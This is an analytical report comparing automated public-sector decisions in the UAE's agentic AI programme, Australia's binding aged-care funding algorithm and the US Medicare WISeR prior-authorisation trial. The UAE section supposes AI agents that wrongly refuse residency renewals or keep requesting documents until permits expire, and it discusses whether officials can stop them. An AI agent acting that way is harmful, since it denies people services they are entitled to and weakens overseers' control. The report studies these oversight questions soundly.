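Progress may have been slower than the launch suggested. When Sheikh Mansour reviewed the project in September, the first phase had produced trained staff, a survey of services and a set of priorities. The use of agents was part of the second phase, according to TAG 91.1's *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project*, so most of the services on the May list had probably not moved to agents by September.

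### Renewing a residency permit

People will be able to ask for government services in their own language through an assistant called Mira, the service with the fullest public description. Saseendran reports that it will start in March 2027 with priority services, including residency, identity documents and passport renewals. The government wants all its services on Mira by the end of that year.

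The table traces the steps of a residency permit renewal for a hypothetical accountant from Manila who works in Sharjah. It is based on Saseendran's report and a description of AI assistants by the UAE Government (2026).

| Step | What Mira is meant to do | Must a person act? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Work out from her message which service she needs | The accountant asks |
| Evidence | Collect information that government bodies already hold | No, if the records are complete |
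| Application | Prepare and present the documents on her behalf | Unclear whether she must approve them first |
| Decision | Unclear | Unclear whether an official or an agent grants or refuses the renewal |
| Follow-up | Track the request until it is complete | Staff help "when needed" |

The accountant is the only person who appears to have to act, and even she may not need to. Officials say Mira will process requirements "proactively", which could mean that it starts the renewal before she asks.

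If all goes well, this would save her trouble. But suppose her employer changed its name in the spring and one register still has the old name. In April the Cabinet approved a policy that makes digital records the official source of core data, and another under which government bodies collect information once and share it. She no longer has to type the same details into five forms, but one wrong entry now affects every service she uses. A clerk could have looked at her contract. If an agent refuses the renewal, she needs a quick escalation route to someone who can change the decision and correct the register, because an expired permit can bring daily fines.

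### The committee's guides

The national committee issued two sets of documents in August 2026, nine days apart. The first contained working rules for the project and an introductory guide, intended to standardise methods and help ministries meet the targets sooner (Al-Ittihad, *الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد" تُطلق "نظام عمل مشروع الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد*, 2026). The second was a practical guide to designing services that agents complete on the user's behalf (24.ae, *الإمارات تطلق دليلاً موحداً لخدمات حكومية ينجزها الذكاء الاصطناعي نيابة عن المتعامل*, 2026).

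According to the UAE Government's English summary, the practical guide tells ministries to build assistants that understand a request, identify the steps, use available information and carry out "authorised actions". The assistants should also protect privacy and offer human support when needed.

The word "authorised" implies that some actions are off limits. The summary does not specify who gives the authorisation, or whether it covers a whole type of action or only one case. It also contains no rules on when an official must approve a step, what the agent must record or who may stop it. "Human support" could mean a staff member who can reverse a refusal, or one who can only explain it.

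The May framework puts each ministry's team in charge of introducing agents, setting targets and choosing the indicators that measure success. Unless the Arabic documents settle the details centrally, the team is also the likeliest place for decisions about what an agent may do. Gulf News' *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi* argues that governments need clear rules on an agent's powers, on human approval and on records. (The Australian Government requires its agencies to identify every task and goal of an agent's workflow at the design stage.)

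For the residency permit, such rules could fit on half a page. They could allow the agent to read the employer register and to renew a permit when all the conditions are met. They could require it to pass the case to a named unit within a day if two records conflict, and forbid it from ever refusing a renewal. An auditor could check the agent's log against these rules, but not against a general instruction to carry out authorised actions.

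### Which decisions are "consequential"

Official descriptions of the agents' role have varied. The April announcement described agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making". It also quoted the prime minister as saying that AI models can act "without human intervention", but he was referring to the technology's capabilities rather than to what the Cabinet had permitted. In May, Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) described models capable of "making decisions independently".

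Later statements give people a larger role. In August, senior official Huda Al Hashimi summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables" (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). The Week's *Human-centric AI* reports that agents may gain autonomy in carrying out and coordinating work, while officials exercise judgement over "consequential matters".

The two sets of statements are compatible if agents settle routine cases and officials settle the rest. How much the agents decide then depends on which cases count as routine. The Week does not define "consequential", and neither do the Cabinet's April and May announcements. A binding text may define it, but the government's public descriptions of the programme do not mention one. A legal definition might come first in health care, where the Cabinet has ordered a federal law on AI that will cover liability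 and patients' rights.

The tax-audit agent shows why the definition matters. A company it picks for inspection may spend weeks looking for old invoices before anyone decides on a penalty, and a company it passes over will not face one. If inspectors signed every penalty, the government could truthfully say that people make the consequential decisions, even though the agent had determined which companies were at risk of a penalty.

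The Week suggests a simpler rule in discussing what India might learn from the UAE. Agents could find cases, gather evidence and recommend action, but a person would review any decision to cancel a benefit, deny a pension or otherwise act against someone. Officials could apply it without debating how important a case is. The rule would protect the accountant from an automatic refusal, but not from an agent that keeps requesting documents until her permit expires.

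In August the committee also extended the programme to policy-making and strategic foresight. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*, this may well test the principle that humans lead. Choosing a policy is consequential on any reasonable definition, so an agent should only advise on it.

### The case for central direction

The government has good reasons to run the programme centrally. The accountant's renewal may need information from several bodies, and none of them could build Mira alone. In November the Cabinet ordered all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira by set dates, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

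At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries will build and run their agents. Ministries can reuse one another's tools, which should cut costs. The government wants at least 90 per cent of its agentic systems to run inside secure government infrastructure. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 technology partners have joined. Without a shared platform, each ministry might buy its own system, and an inspector would have to learn dozens of systems.

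FedAI also has a single point of access, the National AI Gateway. This could make suspension easier, because an authorised official might be able to block a faulty agent in one place. It also means a fault in a shared component could affect many ministries at once.

A deadline also has some merit, because it makes it harder for a ministry to keep testing indefinitely. The Gulf News article on Abu Dhabi calls moving beyond isolated pilot projects one of the biggest challenges for governments that use agents. Still, these arguments support common standards and a common platform more than they support a 50 per cent target. FedAI would save money even if ministries carefully chose only a fifth of their services to move by 2028.

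### What the target does to oversight

The government will assess ministers, directors general and their organisations partly on how fast they adopt agents. The prime minister's announcement, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026), also lists "quality of implementation" and mastery of AI, though quality is much harder to measure than speed.

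This gives a minister a reason not to use her power to suspend an agent. If an agent misreads salary certificates, she could stop it for a month while staff recheck its cases. But the service might then no longer count towards the 50 per cent, and her ministry would look worse than one that had never noticed a similar fault. The adoption target discourages ministers from interfering with an agent, even a malfunctioning one, much as the central-bank laws in Australia and New Zealand discouraged politicians from interfering with an expert.

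Her team also chooses its own indicators, so it could report requests completed per hour, which agents will improve, and leave out the number of wrongful refusals, which someone would have to look for.

The November strategy adds a target to cut the time that government operations take by at least half. Its effect depends on how officials spend their time now. Take two invented services that each need 30 minutes of staff time per case:

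| Service | Collecting papers | Judging the case | Time saved if an agent does all the collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple renewal | 24 minutes | 6 minutes | 80% |
| Disputed application | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 33% |

The ministry can easily meet the target for renewals without reducing the official's six minutes. For disputed applications, it would also have to cut the time for judgement from 20 minutes to 15. The target therefore puts the most pressure on human review in the services that need it most. The pressure would be lower if the government measured the applicant's total wait, because ministries could then shorten the queue instead. It would also be lower if the target applied to the average across all services rather than to each one.

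Another target in the strategy, to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's outputs by 90 per cent, could have the opposite effect. If this means 90 per cent fewer errors, a service that wrongly refuses 50 applicants in every 1,000 would have to reduce that to 5. A ministry could show this reduction only by having people decide a sample of cases afresh before and after the agent takes over. The published targets include no starting figures.

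It is also unclear how the government will count half of its services. A ministry with 100 services might reach the target by converting 50 that issue simple certificates few people request, or 50 that issue permits deciding whether people may stay in the country. If both count equally, the target has the advantage of letting ministries start with the safer certificates.

Two changes would reduce the harm while keeping the target. The government could count a service as converted even if the agent hands hard cases to staff or is temporarily out of use, and it could have someone outside the ministry measure the errors.

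### Who could object

In October Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister for AI, revealed an "agent control tower" that will follow AI agents' decisions, according to Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems and human reviewers will audit the tower continuously. This would be what McCubbins and Schwartz call police-patrol oversight, and it would put a human on the loop if the reviewers can intervene. Neither report explains whether they can stop an agent. The tower also appears to belong to the executive, which set the target.

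Institutions outside the executive have limited power over the programme. The Federal National Council, an assembly with 20 elected and 20 appointed members, reviews bills and can question ministers, but its role is advisory. The state auditor reports to the president, who ordered the programme. Federal courts hear disputes between individuals and the federal government, so the accountant could in principle challenge a refusal. She would need to know what the agent had read and why it refused her, so the missing detail about records matters to her as well as to auditors.

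Journalists are unlikely to publish many warnings, because the country's laws punish publications that damage the state's reputation. Gulf News' report on the November Cabinet meeting reproduces the state news agency's text. The domestic press does carry some debate about control. In a column for The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, Bin Bishr argues that humans must control their AI agents.

Most UAE residents are foreigners whose right to stay depends on government permits. The accountant is therefore more likely to ask her employer for help than to complain publicly. If the employer gets the register corrected by phone, she gets her permit, but the tower's reviewers may never learn that an agent had refused it.

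## Home-care funding that assessors cannot change: Australia

Australia subsidises care for older people in their own homes through its Support at Home programme. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has sorted applicants into eight funding levels, and a separate algorithm has set their priority in the queue. Assessors cannot change either result, even if they have spent hours with the applicant and are sure it is wrong. Australia's law is much clearer than the United Arab Emirates' arrangements about which decisions officials still make. The dispute in Australia is over whether the law is sensible.

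### One assessment from interview to result

Suppose an 82-year-old widow in Bendigo has heart failure and poor eyesight, and her daughter comes every morning to help her wash and dress. The widow applies for Support at Home, and an assessor visits her from an organisation under contract to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate inquiry that an assessment can take up to three hours if the person has complex needs, and that assessors do about 24 per cent of assessments by phone.

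The assessor enters the widow's answers in the IAT, which includes 11 clinically validated tools for matters such as mobility and memory. She uses the ones that apply and then runs the algorithm. It works in three layers, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of papers released under freedom-of-information law, describe:

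1. What the widow can do for herself.
2. How well the help she already has meets her needs.
3. "Compounding factors" that make her case more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and similar help.

The result is a funding level, a place in a more basic home-support programme, or a finding that she is not eligible for either.

The daughter's visits presumably count in the second layer as help the widow already has. If the daughter is moving to Perth in March, the assessor can write that in a free-text box, but the algorithm does not use free text. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, told the senators that using it was "not practical". The notes help the assessor write a support plan after the algorithm has set the level.

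An assessment delegate then makes the formal decisions. She approves the widow's access to care under section 65 of the Aged Care Act 2024 and decides the level under section 78. If the algorithm returns level 3, the delegate must approve level 3, even if she and the assessor both think level 5 is right.

The widow has 28 days to ask the department for a review. If someone finds an error in the assessment, the delegate has 42 days to request a correction.

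### Why the result is binding

The department describes the algorithm as a set of rules, not as AI, and the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) calls it "rules-based" in *Aged care single assessment system*. These descriptions are mostly accurate. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers, but the third uses regression equations, which weight each factor according to statistical patterns in data. In the typology by Rystrøm and colleagues, the tool would combine hand-coded rules with a glass-box model, which experts can inspect.

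The algorithm gets its authority from the law. According to the department's summary of the Act, a delegate must classify people by the criteria, methods or procedures that the Rules prescribe. Section 81-10 of the Rules contains the criteria for each level, and the department reads this section as forbidding any level of ongoing home support other than the one the algorithm produces.

Although a person formally makes the decision, the algorithm has the decision right, because the widow's funding follows its result when the two disagree. Senator David Pocock told officials at the hearing that delegates "can't change it, but they're the decision maker". Atkinson replied that the delegate provides "a point of check and balance" by confirming that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. That check can catch a wrong entry, but it doesn't help the widow if every entry is correct and the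 level is still too low.

The minister has much more power over the results than the assessor does, because the settings are much less protected from interference than the individual results. On 30 January 2026 Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, signed the Australian Government's *Aged Care Legislation Amendment (2026 Measures No. 1) Rules 2026* (2026), which amended the rules on classification and priority without a new Act. The regression equations are not in the Rules, so officials can apparently change them without the minister's signature.

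The minister might also be able to restore an override through the Rules. According to the department's summary, the Act requires delegates to follow the procedures in the Rules, and a procedure could in principle include a person's judgement. Lawyers would need to assess whether the Act allows this, and the department has withheld its legal advice.

### How the override disappeared

The department began prototyping the tool in 2020, and in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people. Atkinson told the Senate inquiry that assessors could override the tool in that trial.

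A three-month national trial that began in April 2023 collected 22,002 assessments, which the department used to build the algorithm. The department asked Taylor Fry, a consultancy, whether the data were good enough. In its review, released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. The consultants considered it prudent to run a classification system for a time before it directly determined funding. They did not examine whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

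The review also found that data were sparse for some measures. Assessors used the two incontinence scales and the depression scale with fewer than 3 per cent of participants, probably because few people met the criteria for them. They also rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important these were.

Assessors began using the IAT on 1 July 2024, according to *New tool to improve aged care assessments*, an announcement by Wells, the minister at the time. The government had apparently already decided to remove the override. The Senate inquiry heard that this decision came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, presented in May 2024. When senators asked who had made it, Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, said it was "made by government". That phrase normally means ministers, but Pugh did not name any.

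Assessors learned of the change much later. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance from the department had promised them an override. In mid-October 2025, officials were still agreeing on how to explain the override rules. On 31 October, the day before the new Act took effect, the department published a manual that limited overrides to recommending residential care or short-term care, such as end-of-life care. It told assessors not to use overrides to move someone between levels of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

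The department's talking points attribute the change to "clear legal guidance", which is compatible with what Pugh told the Senate. Ministers could have chosen the policy in 2024, the Act and Rules then made it law, and officials corrected the manual to match at the last moment. But this was a poor way to tell assessors that they could not override the algorithm, and Liao reports that nobody consulted care providers or consumer advocates before the override was removed.

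The override function is still in the software, and an assessor who uses it must enter a reason. The department said it would monitor overrides and raise improper ones with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, although it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. ANAO notes that the department awarded these organisations five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total. The organisations therefore have a strong reason to discourage their staff from overriding the tool, perhaps even when the manual allows it.

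### The case against discretion

The department's main argument is about fairness. Under the old system, Pugh told the inquiry, people with similar needs received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 per cent of the home-care packages that assessors approved were at level 4, then the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60 per cent. Applicants may be sicker in some places, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The discretion in the old system did not help people whose local assessors were strict.

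Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds from the old programme as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people may leave money unspent when they are saving it for a bad year or cannot find a care worker.

The money is also limited, so giving one person more can make another wait longer. For example, a hypothetical region with A$2 million a year could fund 100 people at an average of A$20,000. If assessors move 20 people up a level at an extra A$10,000 each, they spend A$200,000 that would have paid for ten people still in the queue. Unlike the 20, those ten are people the assessors will never meet. The assessors' mistakes will not cancel out either, because applicants often ask for more care and hardly ever for less.

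The government had good reason to limit what assessors can do, because exceptions that are each humane together make the system less fair.

But the department could have limited the override without removing it. The software already prompts for a reason, and the department could also have required delegates to get a second signature, or capped the number of overrides and published each organisation's rate. If one organisation raised the funding level for 30 per cent of its clients and its neighbour did so for 3 per cent, auditors could investigate the difference.

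Consistency also depends on what the algorithm takes into account. It gives two widows with the same entries the same level, even if one has a daughter who is staying and the other's daughter is about to leave. The department says assessors still use clinical judgement when they choose the entries. This is true, but an assessor who disagrees with a result may be tempted to change "needs some help" to "needs a lot of help" and run the algorithm again. If assessors do this, they are using the discretion the department wanted to remove, without the written reasons that would let anyone check it. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens.

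The department has also attributed wrong results to assessors' entries, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had "missed the point". Both could be right, since bad entries and a bad formula can each produce a wrong level, but an assessor can correct only the entries.

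### Reviews, complaints and waiting times

Officials gave the Senate inquiry figures on reviews earlier in 2026, and Liao reports later ones.

| Since 1 November 2025 | At the Senate hearing | By early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for review | about 800 | 989 |
| Reviews finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Results changed | 24 | 132 |
| Changed, as a share of finalised | 13% | 22% |

There were 170 requests in all of 2024–25. Liao calls the increase nearly sixfold, but the new figure covers about seven months, so the monthly rate rose roughly tenfold, from 14 to 141.

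The 22 per cent also understates how often people succeeded when the department decided the substance of their case. It affirmed 92 decisions and changed 132, so 59 per cent of those reviews led to a different result. Of the other finalised reviews, people withdrew 215 and had no legal standing in 102. The published outcomes do not explain the remaining 65.

The 59 per cent does not measure the algorithm's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review. Reviewers also presumably have to apply the same Rules as the delegate, so many of the changes may have come from better information about the person rather than disagreement with the formula. For the same reason, an affirmed decision shows only that the department thought the Rules led to that level, which could still be clinically wrong.

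The number of review requests also doesn't show how many people are unhappy. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they kept up that pace, fewer than 1 per cent of the people assessed asked for a review in the first seven months. Some of the others were no doubt satisfied. But reviews are a form of what McCubbins and Schwartz call fire-alarm oversight, which depends on the people affected to report problems, and here frail people have to ask for a review within 28 days.

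By April 2026, families, assessors and advocacy groups had also made hundreds of complaints, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). In *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a page of coverage by the trade publication Aged Care Insite, assessors complain that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement.

Complaints led to a change in the rules for people with motor neurone disease, who can deteriorate very quickly. The tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed care, so in June the government gave everyone with the disease priority. A rule like this corrects the algorithm without letting anyone override it, and it treats all the patients alike. But it works best for conditions that can be diagnosed. It is difficult to write a rule for individual circumstances, such as those of a widow whose daughter is about to move.

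Waiting times are weak evidence of the effect of removing the override. ANAO reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and that the average wait was 53.5 days, excluding assessments in hospitals. The algorithm's result became binding the following month, so the loss of the override cannot have caused that queue. People can also wait again after their assessment for a funded place. Aged Care Insite reports that the government released 83,000 additional places in 2025–26 and another 32,000 this financial year. More places should shorten that wait regardless of who or what sets the funding levels.

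### Whether the levels are accurate

Rae has defended the tool as "doing a good job". The Australian Greens, who are not in government, said in *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026) that an investigation by the television programme *Four Corners* had revealed a tool designed to underestimate need. The party was not neutral, as it had co-sponsored a bill to restore the override.

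An expert critique in Aged Care Insite makes a more cautious claim, that the algorithm may systematically give people less funding than experts would. It also warns that each of the 11 validated tools has an error rate and that these errors compound. If each tool were right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57 per cent of people. But an assessor does not need to use every tool with every person, and many errors will be too small to move someone to a different level.

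The critique's more serious objection is that no studies show how well these assessments predict the services people go on to need. A first study could have several clinicians assess the same few hundred applicants without seeing the algorithm's result. If the clinicians mostly agreed with one another and the algorithm gave lower levels, that would be evidence for the critics. If the clinicians disagreed among themselves as much as with the algorithm, Pugh's case against discretion would look much stronger.

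### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed it and called human oversight essential to protecting older people (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). HelloCare was less positive because the Ombudsman was examining complaints about the tool, not the algorithm itself.

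The report came out on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The Ombudsman's concerns included assessors' inability to change results they judge clinically inappropriate, and public information that did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries lead to a result.

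The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments, many of which people did not owe. The government's own response, in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of that scheme as "neither fair nor legal". The two recommendations concern automated decisions in general:

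- People affected should have a clear path to review, and departments should explain the process in plain language. Departments should also publish business rules and algorithms "to enable independent expert scrutiny", in the words quoted in iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.
- A body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing does offer reviews, so the dispute over the first recommendation is mostly about transparency. The Ombudsman said that without more openness the tool was a "technological black box". Documents that the department released show that an official wrote in October 2025 that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". The official was right about the technology, since experts can read a regression equation if they have it, but the department did not publish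 information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed the publication but thought it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce a result.

A good test of openness would be whether a researcher could enter the widow's answers, reproduce her level 3 result, and then change one answer at a time to see what would bring her to level 4. The researcher needs the complete equations to do this and can only guess without them.

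The department defended the algorithm by citing its 22,000 trial assessments and the more than 200,000 from 2024–25. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This difference helps explain Liao's report that the algorithm was "never trialled" before its introduction. The department had tested the questions on a large scale, but apparently not the final algorithm with a binding result.

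The finding of unreasonable administration is about running a system that affects people's health and independence without explaining it properly or letting anyone correct it. That criticism would hold even if the algorithm were usually right. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people got a wrong one, so the finding does not show that the levels are too low.

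The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

The department is understandably cautious about the "best interests" ground. More care is in almost any frail person's interests, so a delegate could use that ground to raise nearly everyone's level. "Clinically inappropriate" is a better test because it depends on whether the level fits the person's condition. Without a definition, though, the gap between 20 and 60 per cent could return.

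### Three remedies

Three remedies were planned or before Parliament in late 2026. They would help different people at very different speeds.

| Remedy | Who may change a result | Ground | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition's bill | A qualified assessor | Clinical judgement that the algorithm is wrong | Probably during the assessment, if the bill becomes law |
| Exceptional-circumstances route | Unclear, but probably a reviewer and not the assessor | Exceptional circumstances | Expected from January 2027, with no known time limit for a decision |
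| Independent review | Nobody in a single case, though it can recommend changes to the system | Faults in how the algorithms set levels or priority | Report due in the first half of 2027 |

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced the bill in 2026. As Liao explains, it would restore the override and require decision notices to explain how the tool contributed to the result. It would also give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they think the algorithm's result was wrong.

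The Senate had passed the bill by early July. The Nationals, an opposition party, said in *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* that only the governing Labor Party had voted against it. But the bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and Aged Care Insite reports that Labor moved to shut down debate.

The bill would be the quickest remedy for the widow, because the assessor could hear about the daughter's move and change the level from 3 to 5 on the same day. The benefit would depend on assessors overriding the right cases, which experiments on human reviewers suggest they don't always do. The right to reassessment could also be expensive. If one in ten of roughly 200,000 people used it, assessors would have another 20,000 assessments to do while new applicants waited. The duty to explain decisions would cost much less, and the government could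 adopt it without the rest of the bill.

The government prefers a narrower approach. In 2026 it added a way to escalate complex cases in which the funding does not seem to match the person's needs. Liao reports that assessors may then revise their entries, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which represents people using aged care, called the arrangement "a sensible approach" but wanted more detail on how people could appeal.

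The government also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes. If the reviewer can substitute a different level, the route will be an override, though a distant one. It should cost less than the bill and would keep most results consistent. Its value depends on what counts as exceptional, and the widow may not qualify because relatives often move away.

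A fault in the algorithm may not qualify either. If the formula gave too little weight to poor eyesight, tens of thousands of applicants might be affected, so none of their cases would be unusual. A route for exceptions handles rare circumstances that the designers could not have foreseen, so it is badly suited to common mistakes, which do the most harm.

The independent review could help fix a mistake that affects many applicants. It will examine how the system sets funding levels and priority, and the government expects to publish the report and table it in Parliament. If the review finds that the formula gives too little weight to poor eyesight, the minister can amend the Rules or officials can change the equations, which would benefit every later applicant. But the widow who applied in November 2025 will have waited well over a year by then, and the change may not help her unless the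 government also reopens old cases.

The review would also be easier if assessors had been able to override the algorithm. Their written reasons would have shown where clinicians thought it went wrong and how often. If thousands of those reasons had mentioned eyesight, for example, the reviewers would know to look at that first. Instead, they will have to reconstruct some of this information from free-text notes and review files.

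In November 2026 a Senate committee published an interim report that called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors can override the algorithm. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care, higher costs, and early admissions to hospitals and residential care. The committee's conclusion goes further than that of the Ombudsman, who did not establish how often the results were wrong. Someone with too little help at home could plausibly end up in hospital sooner, but proving that the algorithm caused the admission would require comparing that person with similar people who received more funding.

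Yesil, a doctor, objects that an override would leave the software's faults in place. That supports carrying out the independent review as well, but it is a weak reason to delay the override until the review is finished. The committee's proposal still needs the support of the House of Representatives, where the government has so far resisted the opposition's bill.

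## A machine may approve, a clinician must refuse: the American Medicare trial

In Australia's home-care programme, the assessor must accept the algorithm's result whether it is generous or harsh. In an American trial that began on 1 January 2026, software may approve a patient's treatment without human review, but a licensed clinician must review the case before any refusal.

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) trial introduces *prior authorisation* for selected treatments under Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Prior authorisation means that a doctor must get approval before treating the patient. Private insurers often require it, but traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely has, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

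### Six states and six companies

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, sets out the trial's main rules in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). The trial runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS chose six technology companies and assigned one to each state. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists the companies.

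The treatments include steroid injections near the spine, fusion of the neck vertebrae and implanted nerve stimulators for sleep apnoea, according to *WISeR Model*, a page by Noridian, the Medicare contractor for Arizona and Washington. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, counts 13 services in the first year. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that in April 2026 CMS postponed two others, deep brain stimulation and a procedure for spinal stenosis, to allow more time for preparation.

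CMS delegated authority to the companies through a notice it published in July 2025 and its agreements with them. It relied on a law that lets the health secretary test new ways of paying for care and waive some of Medicare's rules. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. Regional contractors still pay or deny the claims, but they must follow the company's decision. Each company therefore has a decision right, and CMS lets it leave approvals to a machine.

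### One request for an injection

Suppose a retired bus driver in Spokane, Washington, has pain running down one leg, and her doctor recommends a steroid injection.

1. The doctor sends the company a request with the medical records, either directly or through the regional contractor.
2. The company checks basic details, such as the patient's Medicare number. If one is missing or invalid, it dismisses the request without considering whether she needs the injection.
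3. The company uses software and clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient.
4. If the records meet the rules, the company approves the injection for 120 days. The approval is provisional because Medicare can still reject a claim that the doctor bills incorrectly.
5. If the records seem to fall short, a clinician must review the request and confirm this before the company refuses it.
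6. After a refusal, the doctor may resubmit the request as often as she likes. She may also ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the condition.
7. The doctor may instead give the injection and bill Medicare. Medicare will deny the claim, and she or the patient can then appeal.

The last step makes an appeal risky because the provider has to give the treatment before knowing whether Medicare will pay. A doctor might take that risk with an injection, but a hospital is much less likely to take it with an expensive implant.

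Doctors can also skip prior authorisation. The company then reviews the claim after the treatment, and the doctor has 45 days to send the records. If they don't arrive, the contractor denies the claim.

| Outcome of a request | Must a clinician review it first? | What the doctor can do next | Can the company earn money from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No | Treat the patient | No |
| Refusal | Yes | Resubmit, or treat and appeal | Yes |
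| Dismissal | No | Correct the details and send a new request | No |
| No answer yet | No | Wait, or ask for a faster review if the case is urgent | No |

### What the clinician's review prevents

Under the rule, a program cannot refuse the bus driver's injection by itself. If it misreads her scan, a clinician has a chance to notice. Letting software approve requests is less dangerous than letting it refuse them. A mistaken approval wastes money and may expose her to a needless procedure, but that could already happen before 2026, when her doctor did not need permission.

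The protection does not cover delay. The bus driver goes without her injection while her request is in a queue, and no clinician has to approve the wait. Even after an approval she may have to wait, because each request needs a tracking number, which the contractor's system should produce within 24 to 36 hours. In feedback that EFF obtained, one provider in Ohio reported waiting more than a month and a half for a number.

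It also does not cover requests that doctors never make. If the paperwork takes an hour, a doctor may suggest something else, and the company will have no case to review. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* summarises a study by Neprash, Barnett and their colleagues, who looked for such effects in electronic health records. They compared the six states with the rest of the country from two years before the trial to six months into it. Steroid injections fell by 15 per cent relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 per cent. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not fall significantly, so the trial probably caused the decline.

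The effect on injections shrank from about 21 per cent in the first quarter to 9 per cent in the second, perhaps because doctors had learned what the companies wanted to see. For the other services it shrank only from 21 to 18 per cent. These figures combine refusals, delays and requests that were never made. The study cannot show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary.

The clinician's review may be weak. CMS requires a medical review before each refusal, but its guide sets no minimum time for one and does not require the clinician to form an opinion before seeing the software's result. A clinician with a long queue may simply confirm that result, and research suggests that people often defer to such results. The software may also influence which requests a clinician examines closely, much as the tax-audit agent in the United Arab Emirates could influence which companies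 risk a penalty.

### What one refusal is worth

CMS pays the companies a share of the money that their refusals are supposed to save. For each refusal of a prior-authorisation request that qualifies:

- payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The *regional benchmark* is what Medicare typically pays when a patient in that area has the treatment. The *discount* is the share of such claims that contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It prevents companies from profiting from savings Medicare was already making. The *quality multiplier* depends on a score for measures such as speed and accuracy.

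For a hypothetical treatment with a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 4 per cent, the company's share before the quality adjustment is 25 per cent of $960, or $240.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment for one refusal | Refusals needed to earn $240,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $240 | 1,000 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $228 | 1,053 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $216 | 1,112 |

A company with the worst score can therefore make up the lost income by refusing about 11 per cent more requests. The quality adjustment only weakly deters carelessness that leads to more refusals.

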